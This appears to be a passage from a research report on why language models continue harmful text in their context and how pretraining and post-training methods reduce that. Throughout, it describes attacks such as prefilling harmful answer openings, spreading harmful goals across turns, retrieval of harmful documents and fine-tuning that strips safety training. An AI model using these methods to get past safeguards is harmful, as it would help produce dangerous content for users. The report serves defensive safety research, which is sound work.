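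The prompts should come from threads that no version has trained on, and should stop at the end of a sentence or post. Each could have two forms, one with a toxic last sentence and one with that sentence rewritten to be civil. Since the topic would be the same in both, the difference between the model's continuations would show how it responds to the toxicity itself.

Grading the prompts more finely than toxic or non-toxic would also help. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which presents DeepMind's Gopher models, sorts prompts into four bands of toxicity and reports that more toxic prompts are followed by more toxic output. *GLaM* (2021) reports the same close relationship for a Google model. Among the Gopher models, output toxicity rose more steeply with prompt toxicity in the larger ones, so a test on a billion-parameter model could understate the problem in a bigger one.

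A developer could also vary the length of the prompts, because one insult may influence a model less than a page of them. The prompts from Gehman and colleagues are too short to test this. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) used PolyglotoxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, because its longer prompts draw out toxic text more effectively. A developer could also build long and short prompts from the same threads by keeping more or fewer of the earlier posts.

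Only the continuation should be scored, because a toxic prompt followed by a polite objection can look like a toxic output if a classifier scores them together. *GLM-130B* (2022) scores only the first complete sentence of each continuation, because Perspective seemed to give longer texts higher scores. *Whispering Experts* (2024) replaces Perspective with a fixed classifier, because Google can change the model behind Perspective without notice, which would make it unfair to compare versions of a language model scored months apart.

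People should also check a sample of the continuations alongside their prompts, to catch any that politely agree with a harmful prompt. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their own judgments for text written by people, but only 0.65 for text generated by GPT-2.

The start rate and the continuation rate then need separate reporting, as the share of sampled continuations that are harmful. A common alternative is the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic output in 25 attempts, but this can distort comparisons. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text, and by this measure its toxicity fell from 48% to 23% on harmless prompts and from 88% to 59% on toxic ones. It looks as if the training cut the start rate by half and the continuation rate by only a third. But if all prompts of a kind were equally risky,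 the chance of a toxic output in a single attempt would have fallen from 2.6% to 1.0% on harmless prompts and from 8.1% to 3.5% on toxic ones, which is nearly the same proportion. (Prompts do vary in risk, so these conversions are rough.)

Even after training on non-toxic text alone, GPT-2 wrote toxic text much more often after toxic prompts than after harmless ones, so the same gap in a masked model would prove little by itself. The evidence would have to be that the masked model continues toxic text more often than versions trained on data without the masked passages. With a nearly perfect mask, however, the masked model should have learned to follow toxic text with non-toxic text, and could continue toxic text less often than those versions.

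One part of the test can be done without sampling, by computing each version's loss on every reply in real threads where a toxic comment drew both harmful and harmless replies. If masking teaches a model to elaborate, the masked model should assign higher probability to the harmful replies, relative to the harmless ones, than the version trained only on harmless sentences does. Removing the toxic comment from the context should shrink this difference.

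### How many prompts it would take

Suppose that the masked model continues toxic text in 30% of cases and the version trained on harmless sentences in 25%. With $n$ toxic prompts for each version and one continuation per prompt, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{n}+\frac{0.25\times0.75}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3975}{n}}.$$

At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table shows how many standard errors from zero a true five-point difference would be on average, and how often a test of that size would find it significant.

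| Toxic prompts per version | Standard errors from zero | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 440 | 1.7 | 38% |
| 500 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 1,250 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 3.5 | 94% |

The first row is roughly the number of toxic prompts in a random 2,000 from *RealToxicityPrompts*. A test of that size would miss a five-point difference more often than it would find it, even with the results split by prompt. Tests on harmless prompts need larger samples because the start rate is low. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate requires a sample of about 2,300 per version.

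These figures assume that the two sets of outputs are independent. Giving every version the same prompts and comparing results prompt by prompt would usually lower them. Drawing 25 continuations from each prompt also helps, but much less than using 25 times as many prompts, because continuations of the same prompt tend to be similar.

Testing on more prompts can't make up for too few training runs. If two runs of the same version differ by several points because of the order of the data, using thousands of prompts will only measure that chance difference more precisely. Three runs per version, as in the main SLUNG experiment, is a bare minimum, and the margin of error should include the differences between runs.

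The experiment would need a modest amount of computing. Each run in the SLUNG experiment took up to 36 hours on up to four A100 graphics processors, so three runs of all five versions would take at most 2,160 processor-hours. Anyone who still has the SLUNG models' outputs could take a first step without training anything. The prompts come with toxicity scores, so they would only need to group the 2,000 continuations by whether the prompt was toxic or harmless, then compare Masked SLUNG with the Low-risk Baseline in each group.

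## When does this matter in use, and can later training undo it?

A model that rarely starts harmful text but readily continues it is safe only while its context contains none. Such text can come from users, search results or the model's own output, often without anyone intending harm. Standard safety training after pretraining, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, mostly changes how a reply begins, so it can leave the rate of harmful continuations high. Newer methods lower this rate considerably in the situations they train for.

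### How harmful text gets into the context

Harmful text often reaches a model because a user pastes it in, to have a comment moderated or a leaflet translated. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages along with nine harmless tasks. When the task was translation, the models returned harmful text in 51% of cases. This mostly reflects copying, since a faithful translation of a harmful passage is itself harmful. The models were less likely to produce harmful output in tasks that required them to add more material of their own. The models also differed widely. For a given passage, Qwen3 produced harmful output in an average of 3.9 of the nine tasks, and Llama 3 in 0.2.

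Conversations can also gradually become abusive. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) followed conversations with at least twelve user turns and found that insults and threats rose from 0.53% of users' second turns to 1.25% of their twelfth. Conversations can also move gradually towards a harmful goal. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), models that seemed robust when a single request contained the whole goal became much more compliant when a simulated user spread it over several turns. This may be partly because the model has its own earlier answers in context by the later turns, but each request may also look milder on its own.

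Search tools bring in text that neither the user nor the developer has read. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave unsafe answers most often when one of the retrieved documents contained the harmful answer, and least often when the documents were harmless and irrelevant. Relevant documents can weaken safety even when they are harmless. According to *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time with safe documents. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that even safety-oriented web pages raised compliance with harmful requests by 25% on average. So the tendency to continue harmful text can explain only part of why retrieval makes models less safe.

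Finally, a model can supply the harmful text itself. It usually samples each token from the probabilities it computes, so it will eventually produce an unlikely token, which then becomes context for the next. *GLaM* reports that even after mild prompts, a batch of 25 continuations very probably included one that most people would call toxic.

### How one slip becomes a long passage

The masked model in the worked example follows a harmless sentence with a harmful one with probability 0.001, and a harmful sentence with another with probability 0.29. A test that samples one sentence after each of 1,000 ordinary prompts would find about one harmful output. If 1% of the contexts in real use already contain harm, the overall rate is $0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.29$, or about 0.4%, and about three-quarters of the harmful sentences come from that 1%.

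The chain rule of probability gives the chance of a longer passage. For harmful sentences $h_1$ to $h_n$ after a harmless context $c$,

$$P(h_1,\dots,h_n \mid c) = P(h_1 \mid c)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(h_{i+1} \mid c, h_1,\dots,h_i).$$

The start rate determines the first factor, and the continuation rate determines all the others. When a user or a search tool supplies $h_1$, the first factor drops out, so a low start rate no longer offers any protection.

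Longer replies are also more likely to contain a harmful sentence. At 0.001 per sentence, a reply of 100 sentences has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one. How much harmful text follows depends on the continuation rate, which the table treats as constant.

| Continuation rate | At least 5 harmful sentences after a slip | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (mask with recall 0.9) | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
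| 0.67 (mask with recall 0.5) | 20% | 2.6% |
| 0.80 (no mask) | 41% | 13% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 63% |

The first sentence counts towards the 5 or 10. In this example, most slips end quickly with a good mask, but a fifth of them continue for a paragraph with a poor one.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule to show that a low start rate can be misleading. Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The product is zero, so the model never gives the harmful answer on its own, but it always completes the answer if something else supplies the first token.

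### Do models keep to the tone of their context?

Older models continued toxic prompts with toxic text, and the larger Gopher models did so more strongly than the smaller ones. However, *Scaling Language Models* reports that the larger models wrote less toxic text than the smaller ones when given no prompt. A test without prompts would therefore have made the larger models look safer. The continuations were still consistently less toxic than the prompts.

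Later training weakens a model's tendency to continue harmful passages but doesn't remove it. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compares base models with their Instruct versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The table gives what the paper calls toxicity probability.

| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
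|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

For Llama, the further training cut the figure on non-toxic prompts eightfold and the figure on toxic prompts by little more than a third. This looks like training that fixed the start rate and neglected the continuation rate, but the odds give a different picture. On toxic prompts they fell from 79 to 1.7, a factor of about 47, compared with a factor of about 10 on non-toxic ones. The training had a large effect in both cases, and the continuation rate stayed high because it had started so close to one. (The comparison is rough, since the paper describes its measure both as a frequency and as an average score.)

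*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) found that, in models trained on people's preferences between answers, output toxicity tracked prompt toxicity more closely for prompts of low toxicity (a correlation of 0.43) than for highly toxic ones (0.16). Such models may have learned to avoid the most toxic material, but the weaker correlation doesn't mean that their outputs for highly toxic prompts were mild.

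Real conversations show the same association. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. On every platform, replies tended to be more toxic when the user was more toxic, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Some of these users presumably asked for toxic text or a translation of it, so the correlations can't show how much the models were copying a tone. Chatbots can respond much better when the hostility is aimed at them. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, but the chatbots typically stayed calm.

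Chatbot training separates the user's turns from the model's and includes many examples of polite replies to rude users, but far fewer of what to do when the model's own reply has already gone wrong.

### Using supplied facts is different from elaborating

*Deep Ignorance* tested what happens when the prompt supplies dangerous knowledge that a model lacks. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had filtered documents related to biological threats. They used abstracts of biology papers as a safer stand-in for dangerous material and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

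To answer the questions, a model only had to find a fact in its context, which any model that reads well can do without training on harmful follow-on text. A learned tendency to elaborate would make a model add something the context lacks, such as the next step of a procedure or a second insult. A model can have this tendency without the reading ability, or the reading ability without the tendency. One not trained on biology may answer from an abstract and still be unable to continue a protocol correctly, and a model can join in with an insult without knowing any facts. The questions tested only whether the models could use the information, and the models had no instruction training that might have taught them to decline.

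In a masked model, retrieved text and the tendency to elaborate can reinforce each other. If a search tool returns the first half of a set of instructions, the page supplies facts the model may not have learned in pretraining, and its tendency to elaborate leads it to attempt the second half.

*Deep Ignorance* also tried circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations when they represent the target subject. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But without filtering, circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on harmless Wikipedia text. None of the defences withstood supplied abstracts combined with fine-tuning on the subject.

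### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama and Gemma models with their base versions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test. The researchers also fed harmful answers to both versions and compared their predictions at each token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

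Starting a reply with a refusal is enough to prevent most harmful answers. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they began the chat version's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output in 42% of cases, and in 57% with forty tokens.

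One explanation is that the training data include too few examples that begin harmfully and end safely. People who write examples for a chatbot are unlikely to write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, where the model's own replies earn rewards, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins harmfully, so the rewards barely affect how it would continue if it did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in *Align in Depth*. They found that the second through eighth tokens of a harmful answer were about as predictable to the safety-trained version of Llama 3 as to the base version, and sometimes more so.

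In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a second explanation, based on the training loss. The ordinary loss has little effect on the model at tokens it already predicts, and once a reply begins "I cannot", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove the result when the probabilities of later tokens are close to one. The probabilities they measured were nearer 0.5, which leaves a good deal of training signal, so this may be only part of the reason.

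They call the underlying habit autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a language model to continue in whatever direction the text has taken. Models learn it from all kinds of coherent text, so a high continuation rate in a chatbot does not prove that training on harmful follow-on text caused it.

The problem persisted in 2025 models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 such tokens. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a reply that became harmless without using one would have counted as a failure. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described current safety training as shallow. Its method has the model explicitly assess the request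 before answering. After that decision, the trained model's predictions gradually converge with the untrained model's, so the training still acts early in the reply.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to write the missing examples. Each consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, $h_{\le k}$, and then a refusal $r$. The loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

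The loss mask covers the harmful opening, so the model sees it only as context and is trained only on the refusal that follows. The same mechanism that can teach a model to join in with an insult teaches it to stop in this case, because the text after the masked span is a refusal. Similarly, in the maths experiment by Ye and colleagues, a signal to go back followed every mistake.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. In half the cases $k$ was zero, so that the model also practised refusing from the start, and in the rest it ranged from 1 to 100. Harmful output after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after a forty-token one from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training also reduced harmful output on HEx-PHI from 54.9% to 11.3% when the researchers varied the settings for random sampling, which suggests it may help when the model's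 own sampling produces a harmful opening. The model's win rate against an older model in a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The lesson only partly carries over to harm that appears later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model in three ways and measured how often each version produced harmful output. The harmful text came at the start of the reply in one test and partway through a refusal in the other.

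| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Mid-refusal, 25 tokens | Mid-refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harm at any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

For the last row, they tried 32 random positions in each refusal, inserted 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and trained on the position from which the model most strongly favoured continuing that answer. The model evidently learns something specific to where the harmful text appears. The length of the harmful text also matters. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a Gemma model with recovery training on answers that opened with 500 harmful tokens, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model.

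Reinforcement learning has produced stronger results in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the model's reasoning with up to several hundred words of unsafe thinking from another model. They rewarded a safe final answer and updated the model only on the tokens after the supplied opening. For harmless requests, they supplied needlessly cautious reasoning, which the model had to overcome to help.

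When tests supplied an unsafe opening, a Llama-based model with eight billion parameters gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. A Qwen-based model with 14 billion parameters reached 98.1%, compared with 80.5%. The Llama-based model also became more helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous. These results held when the test openings came from a different model than the training openings.

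Training worked well when half the prompts had flawed openings. When every safety prompt had one, the model did worse because it never practised starting safely by itself. A model needs examples of both starting and continuing. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, a successor from September 2026, also gives half its training data misleading openings and adds a penalty when the reasoning and the final answer don't match.

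Models often have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues interrupted harmful replies by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy using the hidden states at that marker. At the last word the model had written, the two became harder to tell apart as the text grew longer, much as Zhang, Liu and colleagues had found. When Claude Sonnet 4 continued from the inserted marker, its refusal rate rose back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens and without retraining. Masked pretraining is meant to preserve the ability to recognise harm, so a masked model might respond well to this method.

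A developer can also train the model to flag its own harmful replies. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a high probability to a special warning token at any point in a harmful reply, while keeping their other predictions nearly the same. The company running the model can then block the reply. This method barely changes the continuation rate, and it doesn't help once somebody else controls the model.

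### Would this work on a masked model?

None of these experiments used a model known to have been pretrained with a loss mask on harmful passages. Wang and colleagues did give their masked models ordinary instruction training, and average toxicity stayed low afterward, but they leave resistance to deliberate misuse and the effects of reinforcement learning to future work. Recovery training would probably help correct a habit learned from follow-on text, at least in the model's own replies to harmful requests, since 256 examples can redirect a model that continues harmful answers more than half the time.

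Pasted and retrieved text is a harder case, because refusing is often the wrong response. A moderator who pastes in an abusive thread wants it classified, and helping with that is a main reason to keep harmful text in pretraining. The training examples would need to show the model reading the text and doing the task without adding to the harm. Chu and colleagues found that simply telling models to carry out a safety check substantially reduced harmful responses. For search, *SafeSearch* (2025) trained agents with rewards for both safety and usefulness. These agents produced harmful output over 90% less often than an agent trained for usefulness alone, and answered questions about as accurately.

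Most of the recovery experiments also use requests for dangerous help, where a refusal is easy to define and detect. They don't show whether a model would stop politely agreeing with a bigoted comment. To teach this, developers would need examples in which the safe reply is a calm objection or a change of subject. They could add these in post-training or by rewriting pretraining text.

Later fine-tuning can also undo the protection. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. Even fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4%. Their recovery-trained model held up better, especially against harmless fine-tuning, but remained vulnerable to harmful examples. If post-training only suppresses a tendency from pretraining without removing it, a customer who adapts the model for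 an unrelated purpose could bring it back by accident. Anyone who uses an openly released base model gets no such protection.

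## What can be changed during pretraining, and at what cost?

To protect people who use a base model directly, a developer has to change pretraining itself. The developer can mask more text, remove the harmful passage, penalise it, mark it, or change the text that follows it. No experiment has compared all of these by how often the resulting models continue harmful text. The most direct evidence favours penalising the tokens that measurably make a model more toxic. The odds rule suggests that adding better text after harmful passages could help just as much, especially when the classifier misses many of them.

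### Widening the mask

Lowering the classifier's threshold makes it flag more text. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their medical classifier so that it flagged from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters using the resulting loss masks. For large enough models, masking more tokens gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping knowledge of other subjects. Rathi and Radford attribute this to larger models needing fewer examples, which lets them learn the other subjects from the text left unmasked.

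How much extra training text a model needs depends on how much of the corpus the mask covers. Hans and colleagues found that masked models caught up with ordinary ones once they had trained on the same number of unmasked tokens, so masking half of a corpus would roughly double the text needed. Masking toxic text can require much less extra text. Even the very wide mask in Wang and colleagues' main experiment covered only 115 million of 4 billion training tokens, or about 3%, because toxic Reddit documents were a small part of the training data.

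A developer could also lower the classifier's threshold only for text that follows a masked span, where harm is more likely, and leave the rest of the corpus unaffected. In the worked example, harm continues 80% of the time, and a classifier with recall 0.5 on follow-on text leaves a continuation rate of 0.67 in the unmasked text. If a lower threshold raised recall to 0.9 but also masked a fifth of the harmless replies, the rate would fall to 0.33.

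Adding a fixed margin, such as one extra sentence after every flagged one, needs no judgement about the follow-on text. But it masks harmful and harmless sentences alike, so it may not change what the model learns about continuing. In the example with recall 0.9, the only follow-on sentences left in the loss come after the tenth of harmful sentences that the classifier missed. The classifier then masks nine in ten of the harmful sentences among these, which leaves harm at 29% of the remainder, exactly as without a margin. The model gets only a tenth as much practice, which may help in a short training run, but the practice points in the same direction. (This assumes that the model treats missed and caught passages alike.)

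The margin also removes replies that would teach the model to respond to harmful text without continuing it. In the thread studies, at least 70% of replies to toxic comments were not toxic, so a margin over the next comment would remove more than two non-toxic replies for every toxic one. Removing the non-toxic replies that politely agree with the toxic comment is useful, but the margin also removes rebuttals and changes of subject. A margin works better for harmful instructions, because the next sentence is usually another step.

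If the developer masks everything from the harmful passage to the end of the document, and attention stays within each document, training is the same as if the document had been cut off just before the passage. No loss term has the passage in its context, so no gradient depends on it. This stops the model from learning to elaborate on the passage, but it also removes the only reason for keeping the passage and wastes the compute used to process it.

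### Taking the harmful context away

If the classifier misses a harmful reply, token removal teaches the model to write it after a row of placeholders instead of after an insult. Users never type the placeholder, so their prompts may not trigger much of this habit. Deleting the placeholders too would put the reply directly after harmless text and raise the start rate.

Removing text about a subject from the pretraining data is very effective at limiting what a model knows about it. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text needed less than 1/7,000 of the compute to match the token-removal model's loss on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their scores outside biology and medicine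 did not drop much.

The model also becomes worse at recognising the kinds of text left out of its training. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as an unfiltered model, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. This suggests that they had learned to recognise unfamiliar text rather than medicine. A model trained this way might detect that a comment is unusual without being able to distinguish a threat from a crude joke. Toxic text may be even harder to recognise, since most of its words also occur in harmless text and so would not be unfamiliar.

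Dropping whole documents is simpler than masking passages, but it removes any rebuttals those documents contain. It also made Rathi and Radford's model harder to control. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Penalising the harmful tokens

The unlikelihood loss pushes harder on tokens the model already gives a high probability, so it is weak at the start of a harmful passage and strong further in, where the harmful context makes the next token easy to predict. If a model gives "You" a probability of 0.02 after "Is my chain worn?" and the full stop a probability of 0.6 after "You clown", the push on the full stop is 30 times as strong, although the full stop is the least harmful token in the insult. The penalty therefore acts more on the continuation rate than on the start rate, and some of it is wasted on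 tokens that do little harm.

Lowering a token's probability also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. The removed probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already have, so after a harmful passage, the largest share may go to another insult.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share $h$ of the next tokens after some context are harmful, that they are spread evenly over $n$ different tokens, and that the classifier catches a share $r$ of them with no false positives. The total probability $q$ that the model should give to harmful tokens then minimises

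$$-h(1-r)\log q-(1-h)\log(1-q)-hr\log\left(1-\frac{q}{n}\right).$$

The last term is the penalty. With $h=0.8$ and $r=0.9$, as in the worked example, the results are as follows.

| Harmful wordings, equally common | Continuation rate under the unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| Very many | 0.29 |

The rate in the last row is the same as under a plain loss mask. The penalty works well against a stock phrase but adds almost nothing when harm can take many forms, because each form is then too improbable for the penalty to have much effect on it. The penalty also leaves the ordinary loss in place on harmful follow-on text that the classifier misses, so the model still learns to write that text.

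Wang and colleagues ran the only test of this loss on toxic pretraining text. They report a single average over all prompts, so we can't tell from their results how much the penalty lowers the continuation rate.

### Choosing tokens by their influence

All of these methods depend on a classifier that judges how harmful text looks. Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, instead choose tokens by estimating what training on them does to the model. They start with about 10,000 reference examples, each a prompt with a toxic completion, and compute the average gradient $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make such completions more probable. They compute $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ in the same way from harmless completions. A training token with loss $\ell_j$ then gets the score

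$$S_j \approx -(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top \tilde H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell_j,$$

where $\tilde H$ approximates the curvature of the training loss. The score is high if training on the token would make toxic completions more probable relative to harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless gradient keeps common tokens, such as "the", from scoring highly merely because they help with all text.

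Coalson and colleagues select tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where such tokens are most concentrated, and also select the token on each side, until they have selected 2% of the corpus. The training loss then adds $\log p$ for each selected token, where an ordinary loss would add $-\log p$. This is harsher than the unlikelihood loss because the downward push is proportional to $1-p$, so it grows as the token becomes less probable, and the penalty has no lower limit. If they select a token in more than half of its appearances in some context, the loss keeps pushing its probability towards zero for as long as training continues.

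They trained Pythia models from scratch on four passes through a billion tokens of web text and tested them on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Unusually, they report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. The table gives the share of prompts that led a 160-million-parameter model to produce at least one toxic output in 25 attempts. DPO post-trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and RAD uses a second model to steer the choice of tokens during generation.

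| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 31.9% | 25.84 |
| Filtering by word list | 55.1% | 22.9% | 25.63 |
| Filtering by toxicity classifier | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.63 |
| DPO | 52.5% | 13.6% | 26.47 |
| RAD | 17.6% | 1.1% | not given |
| Penalty on influential tokens | 8.5% | 2.4% | 26.77 |

RAD did better on harmless prompts, and the influence method did better on toxic ones. If all prompts of a kind were equally risky, the chance of a toxic output in a single attempt would have fallen sixteenfold to eighteenfold, from 6.3% to 0.4% on toxic prompts and from 1.5% to 0.1% on harmless ones. By the same rough conversion, classifier filtering cut the chance by a factor of about 2.8 on toxic prompts and 2 on harmless ones.

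This is the best evidence that a change in pretraining can make a model continue toxic text much less often. However, the prompts stop mid-sentence, so they mostly test whether a model finishes a toxic sentence, not how it replies to one. The reference examples also came from the same collection as the test prompts, although Coalson and colleagues kept the two sets separate.

Some of the benefit must come from the penalty, not just from better selection. When Coalson and colleagues deleted training examples chosen with a simpler influence score, removing half of the data reduced toxicity by only a third and raised perplexity by 21%.

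To score follow-on text, a developer could use reference examples in which the prompt is a complete harmful passage and the completion continues it. The training tokens that teach elaboration should then score highest, even polite ones like "Good tip". Coalson and colleagues kept every prompt whose completion was toxic, even if the prompt itself wasn't, so they haven't tested this more specific version.

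Scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one H100 processor with the 160-million-parameter model, compared with 145 hours for a model with a billion parameters and no speed-ups. At the faster rate, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 112,500 processor-hours, or under five days on 1,000 processors. However, Coalson and colleagues only showed that scores carry over to models up to 7.5 times larger than the scorer. A large model might need a much larger scorer, which would take correspondingly more processor time.

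### Would masking surprising text help?

Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, choose tokens without any definition of harm. They run a publicly available language model over the training text and compute the average loss over a short window $w$ of tokens:

$$L_w=-\frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{j\in w}\log p_M(t_j\mid t_{<j}).$$

If $L_w$ exceeds a threshold, they mask the window. This works well for secrets, which another model cannot predict. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on code that contained invented private values, then gave it roughly the first three-quarters of each value and 128 attempts at the rest. The model approximately recovered 66.3% of the values without masking and 2.3% with it. Masking had little effect on the model's coding.

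Harmful follow-on text is close to the opposite case, because the reference model has the harmful passage in context when it scores the next sentence. A typical next step in a set of instructions therefore won't have a high loss, but an objection might. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the tokens of "Laminate it and round off the corners" an average loss of 1.2 and those of "Your neighbour will get the fine, so don't" an average of 2.3. With a threshold of 2, the mask would keep the forgery advice and remove the objection. By the odds rule, masking more harmless than harmful follow-on text makes continuation more likely. Nobody has tested the method on harmful text, but it seems a poor fit.

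The method's results on other data support this. When Tyagi and colleagues used it to find 82 kinds of personal information, much of it in ordinary text, it had an F1 score of only 0.28, compared with 0.79 for a detector trained for the task. One variant gives the reference model a description of the text to keep, so that other text becomes more surprising. A developer could include objections and changes of subject in that description, but the variant raised F1 on personal information by less than 0.01.

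It may be more useful to compare how well a model predicts the same reply with and without the harmful passage in its context. If the reply is much easier to predict with the passage, it depends on the passage. Yuan and colleagues mention existing methods that compare a token's loss after a long and a short context, though for a different purpose. Comparing replies this way could narrow the search, but it would find rebuttals as well as agreement, so a classifier or a person would still have to separate them.

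### Marking harmful text

A marker labels nearby text as harmful or unreliable. Developers hope the model will learn to continue harmful text only when the marker is present, so that they can then leave the marker out. Korbak and colleagues tried an early version in 2023, adding control tokens to pretraining text according to scores from a reward model. Lee and colleagues credit that work with showing that such tokens can reduce undesirable output.

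A marker by itself doesn't create this separation. Suppose a developer marks nine in ten harmful passages and misses the rest. If harm continues equally often after marked and unmarked passages, the marker doesn't help predict whether the harm continues, and the best-fitting model continues it at the same rate with or without the marker. The marker changes how the model continues harmful text only if marked and unmarked passages are followed by different kinds of text in the training data.

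Yuan and colleagues used a marker that every later prediction could read. In their experiment with wrong words in web text, they added one of two learned vectors to the model's representation of each input token:

$$h_i^{(0)}=e(z_i)+s\,r_{m_i}.$$

Here $e(z_i)$ is the token's usual representation, $r_{m_i}$ is the vector for "reliable" or "unreliable", and $s$ sets the strength of that vector. The model predicts each token before it reads the token's flag, so the flag affects only later predictions. Every token kept its ordinary loss. This flag undid about 40% of the damage, while a loss mask had undone none.

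The flag worked because the text after a wrong word was unaffected by it, so the model could learn to ignore flagged words. If most flagged passages are followed by more harmful text, the model could instead learn to treat the flag as a cue to continue the harm. Yuan and colleagues also marked every token as reliable when they tested the models. A developer who did the same in deployment would mark a user's pasted insults as reliable. The training data would contain insults marked as reliable only where the classifier had missed them.

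Lee and colleagues get the contrast from fine-tuning. Their method, Token Inoculation, first trains an existing chat model further on biology papers, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. The loss mask covers only the token, so the model still learns to write the hazardous sentences. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token directly before the answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token.

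For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 79.2% to 17.9%. The model's average on tests of harmless knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut WMDP-Bio accuracy further, to 1.9%, but lowered the harmless average to 47.9%. Marking the sentences in the papers contributed to the result, because WMDP-Bio accuracy fell only to 36.9% when the token appeared in fine-tuning alone.

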